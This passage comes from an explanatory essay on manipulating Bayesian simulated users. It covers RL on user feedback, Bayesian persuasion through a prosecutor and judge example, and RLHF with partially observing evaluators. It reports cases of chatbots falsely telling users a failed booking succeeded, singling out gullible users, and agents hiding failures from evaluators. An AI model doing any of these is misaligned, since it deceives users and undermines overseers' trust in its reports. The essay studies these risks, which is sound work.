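# Whether Bayesian rational simulated users can be manipulated

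## Simulated users, Bayes' rule and what counts as manipulation

A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person when developers train or test an AI system. It takes in the system's output, such as a message, a list of articles or a piece of advice, and responds as a person might, with a click, a rating, a purchase or a reply. Researchers use simulated users partly to find out whether an AI system would learn to manipulate people, and the result depends on how the program forms beliefs and makes choices. One common design, the Bayesian user, revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, and then picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average result by its own preferences. Whether an AI system can manipulate a Bayesian user depends partly on mathematics and partly on how "manipulate" is defined.

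### Why researchers simulate users

The worry comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries out actions and an algorithm makes those that earned a high numerical reward more likely. If the reward consists of clicks, approval or agreement, a system can raise it by serving people better or by changing the people who supply it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give several reasons why user feedback can reward the wrong behavior. People like to hear their own views confirmed, and they often rate an answer before its bad effects show. They also cannot see everything a chatbot does. In one of the paper's simulations, a chatbot whose booking tool had failed learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through.

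Testing for manipulation on people would mean exposing them to it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) calls for strong ethical safeguards in any test of interactive persuasion, and suggests using synthetic personas or consenting participants. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that simulation also lets an experimenter check whether a system has changed a user's preferences, because a simulated user's preferences are in the code, while a real person's true preferences can't be looked up.

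Before 2020, researchers were simulating users to estimate how recommender systems, the programs that choose which items a person sees, change the people who use them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, used simulated users to test which training methods lead a system to exploit the changes it causes. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. Their toy news recommender was scored on how well it predicted which type of article a user would click. Whenever a type of article took the top position, the user's interest in that type rose, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Krueger and colleagues trained the recommender in the ordinary way and then with an added outer loop, which ran twenty copies side by side and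 regularly overwrote the worst fifth with copies of the best. The outer loop made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made the users' interests drift faster and further. The drift itself occurs "by construction", as Krueger and colleagues stress, so the experiment is evidence about which training methods exploit drift, not about how much real readers' interests drift.

In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 experiment, the simulated users followed a psychological model adapted from an economic model of chosen preferences. At each step, the user picks an item from a short list, then shifts toward preferences that will be easier to satisfy with the content the user expects to see. A recommender optimized for long-run engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one optimized only one step ahead. Measured by the users' initial preferences, the long-run recommender scored −0.08 and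 the one-step recommender scored 1.99. This result also depended partly on the design. The researchers chose a set-up in which the incentive to shift preferences would affect the recommender's behavior, and they say that not every real setting will have that property.

### The loop, step by step

More recent tests use chatbots. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained eleven language models in three environments adapted from Williams and colleagues. In one, users ask for advice about a harmful habit they have not yet taken up. For instance, an aspiring fashion model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin. Each round of training has the same four steps.

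1. The system acts: the chatbot reads the user's message and writes five candidate replies.
2. The user updates: a second language model, which plays the user, reads each reply together with a note on what this user wants.
3. The user responds: the second model predicts how satisfied the user would be and returns a score.
4. The response becomes reward: the training algorithm compares the five scores and makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

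Half of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that their ratings followed short-sighted wishes with harmful consequences. The other half's ratings roughly tracked their long-term interests. In an example from Eshuijs and colleagues, the chatbot urges the aspiring model to go for it, while a stressed new parent who asks for alternatives to smoking gets advice about relaxation techniques and a doctor. The effect of model size depended on the environment. Where the prompt cast the chatbot as a therapist and described the user as vulnerable, larger models exploited gameable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation). In the advice environment, where the chatbot had to infer gameability from a validation-seeking tone, larger models exploited gameable users more (+0.81).

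A system in such a loop can learn to exploit only the weaknesses that the user model contains. For example, if the simulated user never rates flattery above candor, training won't teach the system to flatter for reward. But a weakness doesn't have to be common to be exploited. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot learned to single out gullible users even when they made up 2% of the population. The training method also limits what the system can learn, because an algorithm can reinforce only replies that the system tries.

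The program that plays the user is therefore the part of the experiment that most needs checking, yet it often has the least evidence behind it. Eshuijs and colleagues compared their measure of harm with the ratings of three human annotators and found close agreement. They checked the simulated user only against another language model, and found low agreement. Simulated users can also have weaknesses that people lack. In the conversations that *PRISM-X* (2026) compared, simulated users were more sycophantic than human ones. Such errors also matter outside the laboratory, since developers can use the same loop to build products. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that assistants trained on the simulated user's own ratings outperformed those trained on an outside judge's ratings, and that their training used much less computing power.

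### Bayes' rule and the three parts of a user model

In the chatbot loop, the second step is opaque. The language model that plays the user keeps no separate record of what the user believes, so a high score might mean that the reply informed the user, misled the user or merely pleased the user. A Bayesian user makes this step explicit. It holds a probability for each way the world might be, and Bayes' rule determines how a message changes that probability. In terms of odds, the rule reads:

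posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the message if the claim is true ÷ probability of the message if it is false)

The prior odds are the user's odds before the message, and the posterior odds are the user's odds after it. The two probabilities in the bracket are called likelihoods, and their ratio measures how strongly the message supports the claim.

Suppose a buyer thinks a used car is equally likely to be sound or faulty, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A mechanic whose reports are right 60% of the time says the car is sound. That report has a probability of 0.6 if the car is sound and 0.4 if it is faulty, a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%. A buyer who initially thought the car had a 20% chance of being sound would have prior odds of 1 to 4 and posterior odds of 1.5 to 4, or a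 probability of about 27%.

To turn this calculation into a user model, a designer has to fix three things.

The updating rule determines how the user's beliefs change in response to a message once its likelihoods are known. A Bayesian user multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, as above. A user with a different rule might count a photocopy of the mechanic's report as a second report and update again, to 69%.

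The user's likelihoods depend on what the user believes about the sender, meaning whoever chooses what the user sees, here the seller of the car. Suppose the seller has two independent reports, each right 60% of the time, and shows a favorable one whenever there is one. The chance that at least one report is favorable is 84% if the car is sound and 64% if it is faulty. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.3, and a favorable report from this seller justifies only a 57% probability that the car is sound. An informed Bayesian user, who knows how the seller selects reports, reaches that figure, while a naive Bayesian user, who thinks there is only one report, reaches 60%. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly and differ only in what they believe about the seller.

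The user's preferences assign a value to each outcome. If the buyer gains 420 euros from buying a sound car and loses 580 from buying a faulty one, buying pays on average only when the probability that the car is sound is above 58%. The naive buyer, who puts that probability at 60%, therefore buys the car, while the informed buyer, who puts it at 57%, does not.

A standard Bayesian user has fixed preferences, so a system can influence only the user's beliefs. Messages can change what the buyer believes about the car, but not what the buyer wants from a car. In the experiments of 2020 and 2022, by contrast, users' tastes changed with what the recommender showed them.

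### What manipulation can mean

On one common understanding, manipulating people means getting around their reason. If that is right, a Bayesian user is immune by definition, and no experiment is needed to show it, because every influence on its choice passes through a correct update and a consistent weighing of outcomes.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, calls this the "Bypass or Subvert View", describes it as the dominant view if there is one, and argues that it is false. Some manipulators do bypass reason altogether, as in philosophers' stories about brainwashing or remote control of a brain. But a politician who privately doubts all religion and quotes Scripture to win over religious voters depends on their reasoning: they must infer from the quotations that he is like them. A defender of the view can reply that the politician subverts the voters' reason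 even though he uses it. Gorin therefore goes through several senses of "subvert". Frightening the public before a vote on a security law interferes with deliberation directly. A doctor who says that 10% of patients die from a treatment, in place of saying that 90% survive, exploits a flaw that was already there. (This would fail with a Bayesian user, for whom the two sentences state the same fact.)

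In the case most relevant to Bayesian users, Jacques is convinced that life would have no meaning without God and that he would then have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, looks for the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques reflects calmly, accepts them and kills himself. James does not interfere with his reasoning or exploit a flaw in it, and Jacques acts rationally at every step by his own beliefs and values. Yet James seems plainly to have manipulated him. Gorin concludes that one person may manipulate another by offering only good reasons or sound arguments.

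The defender could reply, as Gorin also considers, that the function of reason is to respond to the reasons there really are, and that Jacques failed at this because he had no good reason to die. This reply may work for people, but it does little to show that a Bayesian user is immune to manipulation. Bayes' rule and expected utility test whether beliefs and choices are consistent, and they contain no standard by which a user's values could be mistaken. A Bayesian user is rational in the same narrow sense as Jacques, whose rationality did not protect him from manipulation.

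Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, locates the wrong of manipulation in the attempt to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions (the "levers") away from the ideals for each. Beliefs should be true and attention should go to what is relevant, desires should follow one's judgment about what there is reason to do, and emotions should suit the facts. The account covers lying, tempting and sulking, as well as manipulation through true statements. In *Othello*, Iago steers Othello with red herrings, and a charity manipulates by omission if it keeps quiet about how much of each donation goes to its own salaries.

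The account gives mixed results for a Bayesian user. A red herring has no effect, because a fact that is equally likely whether or not the claim is true has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Omission can work very well, as the naive car buyer shows. If James's arguments were good, it is hard to see which of Jacques's levers he moved the wrong way, so Noggle's ideals don't clearly explain why Gorin's example would be manipulation.

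A third group of accounts makes secrecy central. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a definition from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who hold that a manipulator influences decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how a person decides. Whether a Bayesian user can be manipulated in this sense depends on what counts as a vulnerability. A Bayesian user has no defect in reasoning to exploit, but if vulnerability includes not knowing how the sender selects what to send, the naive user is vulnerable and the informed user is not. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, instead requires covert steering toward an objective that is hidden from the user. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022)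 rejects the requirement of secrecy, on the grounds that people can be aware of an influence, understand how it works and still be manipulated by it.

Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, identifies it by the manipulator's reasons for choosing one means of influence over another. This would explain the verdict on James, but it is hard to apply to a program that has only a reward. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a survey chapter, finds serious difficulties in the notable attempts to define manipulation and raises the suspicion that no definition will capture it.

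In 2023, Carroll and colleagues proposed four criteria for manipulation by AI systems in place of a definition: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if influencing the person raises its reward. To check this, researchers can draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action through the person to the reward. A system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behavior will serve an objective. This does not imply that the system is conscious, and researchers disagree on how to measure intent. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which the person knows about and accepts, and from coercion, which the person knows about but does not accept. For harm, they adopt a comparative definition, under which an action harms people if they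 would have been better off, on balance, without it. It is difficult to choose what to compare with, because a person's beliefs and tastes would have changed somewhat in any case.

Simulation makes incentive, harm and covertness much easier to assess, but intent is as hard to establish as before. The experimenter wrote the reward, so the incentive can be inspected. The preferences are in the code, so harm can be calculated. Covertness appears as a difference between how the sender selects messages and how the user believes the sender selects them.

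### Three questions for any simulated user

The criteria suggest three questions that a simulation can answer, and each needs a separate answer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly separates method from effect in tests with people. It counts manipulative cues in a model's replies and independently measures whether participants agree to act.

One test is whether the user's beliefs are less accurate than they would be under an impartial sender, who has the same information and passes it on without regard to what the user will do. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses belief shift to gauge the effect of manipulation, but good teaching shifts beliefs too, so a shift proves little without this comparison. In the car example, an impartial seller would hand over both reports. Both buyers' beliefs are less accurate than they would be in that case, because the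 naive buyer's 60% is too high and the informed buyer never gets the second report.

*Is the user worse off by their own preferences?* A buyer who saw both reports would buy only when both were favorable, and would gain 29 euros on average over all the cars on offer. The naive buyer, who sees the seller's selection, loses 9 euros on average. The informed buyer never buys, and so neither gains nor loses anything. A standard Bayesian user has only one set of preferences to judge by. When a user's tastes change, someone has to decide whether the old or the new ones count, and Ashton and Franklin argue that the answer depends on which tastes the person wants to have. They fault the 2022 recommender study for leaving this out, since some people welcome how a recommender changes them.

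*Was the method hidden from the user?* The seller's method was hidden from the naive buyer, who thought there was only one report. The informed buyer knew exactly how the seller chose and still did 29 euros a car worse than under an impartial seller.

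## A prosecutor and a judge: how far selective evidence can move a Bayesian

The car seller in the previous section could only choose between two existing reports. A sender who also decides what evidence will exist can influence a user more, even one who knows exactly how the sender works. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much more in *Bayesian Persuasion*. Bayesian persuasion is a form of information design, which means choosing what a user will learn in each state of the world to influence what the user does. The sender commits to a disclosure rule in advance, and a Bayesian user who knows the rule sees the result and acts on it.

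### The prosecutor's best investigation

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She gains 1 from a just decision and 0 from an unjust one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is 0.5 or more. The prosecutor gains 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe that the probability of guilt is 0.3.

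The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome, so he can't invent or hide a result. But through his choices he controls how likely each result is if the defendant is guilty and how likely it is if the defendant is innocent.

Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits all 100, because each is more likely innocent than guilty. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30. The prosecutor can double that number with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. It then returns "guilty" for 60 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent. The judge's prior odds of guilt are 3 to 7, and a "guilty" result is 7/3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for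 an innocent one, so her posterior odds are 1 to 1, just enough for her to convict all 60. She does this knowing that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The prosecutor can't do better. If "guilty" came up for 31 innocent defendants, the probability of guilt after that result would be 30/61, or 49%, and the judge would acquit everyone. Giving a guilty defendant the result "innocent" wouldn't help him either, because each guilty defendant who is convicted allows one innocent defendant to be convicted too. Under the investigation that is best for the prosecutor, the judge is certain of innocence when she acquits and indifferent between the two verdicts when she convicts.

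Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor wants. In this example the assumption hardly matters, because with 29 innocent defendants in the group the probability of guilt is 50.8%, and the prosecutor gets 59 convictions without relying on a tie. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, prove that with finitely many states and actions, how users break ties doesn't affect the sender's payoff, except for a negligible set of user preferences. In their exception, the judge can impose either life in prison or death and regards the two as equivalent, while the prosecutor prefers an acquittal to an execution. No evidence can make this judge strictly prefer the life sentence. If she breaks ties against the prosecutor, he does best by providing no evidence.

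The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision changes at a threshold. Evidence that sometimes raises her belief in guilt must at other times lower it, but lowering it does not hurt him, since she was going to acquit anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, a sender benefits if the user would not already choose what the sender wants and small changes in belief around the prior would not change the user's choice.

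### Bayes plausibility and the limit it sets

The reason that evidence can't push a Bayesian in one direction only is a property called Bayes plausibility: the user's posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average out to the prior. To derive it, take any result of the investigation and multiply its probability by the judge's belief in guilt after seeing it. The product is the probability that this result occurs and the defendant is guilty. Adding up the products for all possible results gives the probability that the defendant is guilty, which is the prior. For the prosecutor's investigation:

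0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

This leads to a simple limit. Suppose that a sender wants to raise a user's belief to at least some threshold and succeeds with probability q. The successes contribute at least q × threshold to the average. The failures contribute at least zero, because no probability is negative. The average equals the prior, so q × threshold can't exceed the prior, and therefore:

chance of reaching the threshold ≤ prior ÷ threshold

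The prosecutor can get convictions in at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%, of cases, and he reaches that limit. If the judge required a 90% probability of guilt instead of 50%, he could get convictions in at most a third of cases. Out of 100 defendants, she would convict the 30 guilty ones and about 3 innocent ones.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes plausibility is the only restriction, so any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some investigation. The probability of a result in a given state is the state's posterior probability after that result, times the overall probability of the result, divided by the state's prior probability. For example, an innocent defendant gets the result "guilty" with probability 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7.

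The same limit applies to a conversation of a hundred messages as to a single report, because the user's belief after each message must equal, on average, the belief they held just before it. The limit holds even if the sender can stop when the user's belief is highest.

But the limit applies only to the average over cases, so it doesn't protect individual defendants. Each innocent defendant has a 3/7 chance of conviction, whereas a fully informative investigation would have cleared all of them.

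### Finding the best rule from a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow's general solution can be read off a graph with the judge's belief in guilt, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff is 0 when the belief is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher.

If an investigation leaves the judge at one of two beliefs, the judge's average belief must equal the prior. The prosecutor's average payoff is then the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the step. The best line runs from belief 0 and payoff 0 to belief 0.5 and payoff 1, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. Finding the greatest height at every possible prior traces the concave envelope of the payoff, the lowest curve that never bends upward and never falls below the original graph. Here the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as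 the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. A sender gains from persuasion exactly when the envelope is above the original graph at the prior.

The same drawing works when the user has more than two options. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) gives an example in which a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The firm invests nothing if it thinks the probability of a good economy is below 25%, 1 unit if it is between 25% and 75%, and 2 units if it is 75% or higher. With a prior of 50%, her best report moves the firm's belief to 25% half of the time and to 75% the other half. If the firm breaks ties in her favor, it then invests 1.5 units on average, compared with 1 unit without a report.

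The shape of the payoff also determines whether partial disclosure is worth using. If the payoff curves upward everywhere, every line between two points on it lies above it, so the sender should disclose everything. If it curves downward everywhere, the sender should disclose nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to a lobbying group that funds a study for a well-meaning politician. The group commissions either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how strongly its preferred policy varies with the facts. They note that this doesn't match the observation that industry-funded studies often favor the industry. They suggest, among other explanations, that such studies target people who are not fully rational, or that lobbying groups can't commit to leaving the results unaltered.

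### Zero harm or 30 points of harm

By her own standard of just decisions, the judge does exactly as well with the prosecutor's evidence as she would with none. Of 100 defendants:

| Evidence | Convictions | Guilty but acquitted | Innocent but convicted | Just decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Prosecutor's investigation | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

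On a comparative definition of harm, whether the prosecutor harms the judge therefore depends on the baseline. She is no less accurate than she would be with no evidence, but 30 percentage points less accurate than she would be with full disclosure. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude their paper by remarking that if persuasion systematically harms people in the real world, limited rationality may be at play. That inference works if harm means doing worse than with no information, which can't happen to their judge. But a perfectly rational judge still does 30 points worse than she would with an honest adviser, so the inference fails if that counts as harm.

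A researcher also has to define what counts as an honest adviser. The prosecutor reports every result truthfully, so an impartial official who took over his finished investigation would tell the judge the same things. The whole loss comes from the prosecutor's choice of what to investigate. To detect it, the researcher has to compare him with an impartial adviser who has the same power to gather evidence, rather than one who only has the evidence he gathered.

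Measuring the judge's beliefs also gives a different result from measuring her decisions. The average squared error of her belief is 0.21 with no evidence, 0.15 with the prosecutor's investigation and 0 with full disclosure, so the investigation makes her beliefs more accurate. It doesn't improve her decisions, because it replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions, and her preferences count these errors as equal, though the defendants would not.

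### Why free information can't hurt a lone Bayesian

The tie at 70% is the worst the prosecutor can do to this judge. If she decided in advance to acquit whatever the investigation found, she would be right in 70% of cases, since the investigation doesn't change who is guilty. If she instead waits for the result and picks the better decision, she does at least as well after every result, and therefore on average. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) uses a similar argument to give a short general proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of a lone Bayesian who interprets it correctly.

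A second graph shows why the judge gains nothing either. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) describes information as a spread of posteriors around the prior, and its value as the resulting rise in the average height of a convex curve, one that never bends downward. The judge's curve shows her chance of a just decision at each belief in guilt. It is V-shaped, falling from 1 at belief 0 to 0.5 at belief 0.5 and rising back to 1 at belief 1. The prosecutor's investigation leaves her at belief 0 or 0.5, both on the left arm of the V. That arm is straight, so her average chance is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as before the investigation. She would gain only if some result took her past 0.5, where convicting is strictly better than acquitting.

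The argument is a simple case of a theorem that the mathematician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that one experiment is at least as good as another for every Bayesian, whatever their prior and preferences, exactly when the second is a noisy version of the first. The prosecutor's investigation is a noisy version of full disclosure because it is equivalent to a perfect test with 3/7 of the "innocent" results relabelled "guilty" at random. In many pairs of experiments, neither is a noisy version of the other, and the amount of information is then an unreliable guide to its value. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives an example in which changing a signal's noise raises a single decision maker's expected utility while reducing the amount of information transmitted.

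The guarantee can fail if any of its conditions is not met. One condition is that the user is alone, because information can change what other people do. Suppose two neighbors know that one of their houses will flood, but not which, and plan to sign an agreement to share the loss. If a public forecast identifies the house before they sign, the other neighbor has no reason to sign, so both would have preferred beforehand that nobody publish it. The sender may also react to what the user knows. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows that in some two-player games, a user who learns more before hearing from the sender ends up worse off. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method of working with beliefs alone no longer applies when several users care about each other's choices and receive private messages.

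The information must also be free, which it isn't if reading takes time and attention. Above all, the user must interpret it correctly. A judge who mistook the prosecutor's investigation for a perfect one could be led to convict all 100 defendants, though only 30 are guilty. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) points out that when users don't follow Bayes' rule, it isn't clear whether to measure the value of information by the correct posterior or by the user's own. It finds that information may remain valuable to these users only when measured by their own posterior. Such a simulated user could expect to benefit from messages that make it worse off.

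### What the sender loses without commitment

The prosecutor's 60% depends on the strong assumption that he fixes the investigation in advance, the judge knows its design, and he reports whatever it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption for settings with outside enforcement. For example, United States law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favors the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone.

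For a deployed algorithm, the assumption requires the system to keep to a fixed rule for what it shows in each state of the world, and the user to know that rule. Unchanged software can keep to a rule more reliably than a prosecutor can, but companies update their systems, and a system that keeps learning from clicks changes its rule whenever a change earns more reward. Most people have never seen the rule behind their feed, and publishing the code of a large neural network would not tell them how often it recommends a bad product.

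Without commitment, the prosecutor may get no convictions. Kamenica and Lin (2025), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, consider a prosecutor who knows the truth and can freely send any message, which economists call cheap talk. He would claim guilt in every case, so the judge would learn nothing from the claim and acquit everyone. They also consider a prosecutor who can commit but cannot randomize, so he must treat all innocent defendants alike. His best option is then a fully informative investigation, which gets convictions in 30% of cases.

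Kamenica and Lin prove that, for almost all preferences, a sender gains from commitment if and only if the sender's best rule involves randomizing. Part of the reason is that when the best rule doesn't randomize, the user's choice in each state is already the one the sender likes most among the choices the user makes under that rule. The sender then has no temptation to break the rule and gains nothing by promising to keep it. The prosecutor is tempted to break his rule, because he would rather change the results of 40 of the 70 innocent defendants. With two actions and many states, commitment makes a difference for about three quarters of all possible combinations of preferences.

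A sender who can hide evidence but not forge it may still do as well as one who commits. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026), the sender can run experiments in private and disclose only some of the results. The user can verify what the sender discloses but doesn't know how many experiments there were. The sender can reach the full-commitment payoff if it can always run at least one experiment and the user has some response that the sender never prefers to the responses the best rule would produce. For the judge, acquittal is such a response.

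Arieli and Stewart's construction can be applied to the judge. Suppose the prosecutor can run either one test or two, with equal probability, and the judge doesn't know which. He uses a test that always flags the guilty, and reports "guilty" if any test he runs flags the defendant. The judge allows for this selection, so each test has to be stricter than before, flagging about 32% of innocent defendants instead of 43%. Overall, about 43% of innocent defendants are still reported guilty, and the prosecutor still gets convictions in 60% of cases. Arieli and Stewart's result is for the equilibrium that suits the sender best, and they note that under a stricter notion of equilibrium the sender sometimes can't get the full payoff. The result also depends on evidence that the user can check, so it doesn't extend to a chatbot that can make up its sources.

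In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, the sender announces a rule, but can interfere with the report with some probability. The user sees the report without knowing whether the sender interfered. In the judge example, a prosecutor who can interfere always reports "guilty", and he compensates by announcing an investigation that flags fewer innocent defendants when he doesn't interfere. This keeps his conviction rate at 60% as long as his reports are free of interference at least 4/7 of the time, about 57%. At exactly 4/7, the investigation has to be perfectly accurate when he doesn't interfere. Below 4/7, interference alone gives the report "guilty" to more than 3/7 of innocent defendants. No announced rule can make up for that, so his conviction rate drops to zero.

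The judge does no better on either side of the cliff, but other users can benefit from a less credible sender. In the investment example, the firm's expected profit is 0.25 both with no report and with the leader's report when she can't interfere. If she can interfere a third of the time, she has to commission a fully revealing report to be believed at all, and the firm's expected profit rises to a third. However, Lipnowski and colleagues find in their 2024 paper that for most user preferences, a sender with slightly less than full credibility gets almost the full-credibility payoff.

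People also respond to commitment roughly as the theory predicts. In laboratory experiments, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, found the predicted opposite effects of commitment on how much information gets through with verifiable and unverifiable messages. But some senders showed what the paper calls "commitment blindness", disclosing too much when messages were verifiable and too little when they were not.

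None of these variations lets the prosecutor beat the original 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior. So 60% is still an upper limit when commitment is weak or absent, provided the judge correctly allows for how the prosecutor behaves.

### A recommender and a buyer

An upper limit that holds under so many conditions is useful for testing AI systems. Suppose a shopping app shows a simulated buyer one product at a time and either recommends it or doesn't. Of every 100 products, 30 suit the buyer. The buyer gains 1 from buying a suitable product and loses 1 from buying an unsuitable one, so it buys when the probability that the product is suitable is at least 0.5. The app earns the same commission on every sale.

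The numbers here are the same as in the prosecutor example. Under the best known rule, the app recommends all 30 suitable products and 30 of the 70 unsuitable ones. The buyer makes 60 purchases and breaks even, which is no better than having no app. Under full disclosure, the buyer would make 30 purchases and gain 30.

Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, apply the same figures to a used-car seller whose buyers see only how many cars the seller passes and fails. The seller would rather keep a good unsold car than a bad one, and so could fail all the good cars and pass bad ones instead, while still passing 60%. Buyers anticipate this, and no car is sold. An app on a flat commission would gain nothing from such a swap, and Lin and Liu prove that every disclosure rule is credible when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. But if the app earned a higher margin on unsuitable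 products, it would have the same incentive to swap as the car seller. *Persuasion for the long run* similarly finds that public summary statistics about a sender's past accuracy, which are common online, can substitute for commitment.

A researcher can use the limit as a benchmark by training the app to maximize its commission and comparing its sales with the 60% ceiling. An app that sells 45 products out of 100 to an informed buyer has reached three quarters of the maximum. The researcher also needs to count how many of the recommended products were suitable, because an app that sells 30 products may be disclosing everything or may be recommending 15 suitable and 15 unsuitable ones.

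Over 1,000 products, chance moves a sales rate at the 60% ceiling by about 1.5 percentage points, so a rate of 70% is almost certainly not luck. No skill can beat the ceiling against an informed Bayesian buyer, so either the buyer's prior doesn't match the actual share of suitable products, the buyer's threshold is lower than the researcher thought, or the buyer misreads the recommendations. Misreading can be introduced by accident. If a programmer tells the buyer to accept every recommendation, the app will learn to recommend everything and sell every product. An informed buyer has to work out again what a recommendation means each time training changes the app's rule.

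*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) applies this theory to language models that try to move other language models toward claims taken from debate datasets. It uses the concave envelope to define the largest possible gain. Cheng and You also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning against a fixed receiver. They report that its gains became comparable to those of much larger models and carried over to other receivers.

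It's less clear that the ceiling applies to Cheng and You's receivers. During training, the receiver gets the message, the prior and its own payoffs, but not the sender's rule, and its parameters stay fixed while the sender learns. Forty-five people assessed 149 transcripts to check the receiver's realism, and Cheng and You conclude that its updates were reasonable in direction and size. But a receiver could pass that check even if its posteriors don't average out to its prior, and a sender could then gain by exploiting its errors as well as by choosing information.

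*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lets both sides adapt. Language models play the sender and the receiver in versions of the courtroom problem and of a professor writing recommendation letters, and an algorithm repeatedly improves each side's instructions in response to the other's. The paper reports reproducing the theoretical results for the classic problems. This setup is closer to the judge's situation, because a receiver that adapts to the sender's current rule has a chance to discount it.

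## An evaluator who sees only part of what an AI system did

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks such as installing software. While a buyer responds to a message by buying or not buying, a person who evaluates an agent responds with a judgment that training turns into the agent's reward. The evaluator often sees only a log or summary of the work, so the agent can earn more reward by working better or by changing what the evaluator sees.

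Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out which of these the training favors. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm trains the agent to get high scores from the reward model.

### From a log to a rating

In the formal set-up, a state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including facts the evaluator can't see, such as whether the agent suppressed an error message. A run is a sequence of states, and its return is the total reward of those states under the evaluator's preferences. Each state produces an observation, such as a line in a log, and different states can produce the same observation.

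From the log, the evaluator forms a belief, which is a probability for each run that could have produced it. Her estimated return is the average over those runs:

estimated return of a log = sum over runs of (probability of the run given the log × return of the run)

When she compares two logs, she usually prefers the one with the higher estimate, but with some noise:

probability of preferring log A to log B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (estimate for A − estimate for B)))

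A larger β means less noise. With enough comparisons, the frequencies of her choices reveal the differences between her estimates. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it treats these estimates as the true returns. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, the optimal agent under RLHF is the one with the highest average estimated return, so training optimizes how the runs look to the evaluator.

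The proof works for any belief, rational or not. A Bayesian evaluator would start from a prior over the agent's possible policies (rules for choosing actions) and update on each line of the log.

### Hiding failures and paying to impress

For each run, the evaluator's error is either an overestimate or an underestimate. Averaged over all of an agent's runs, these errors satisfy a simple identity:

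average overestimate − average underestimate = average estimated return − average true return

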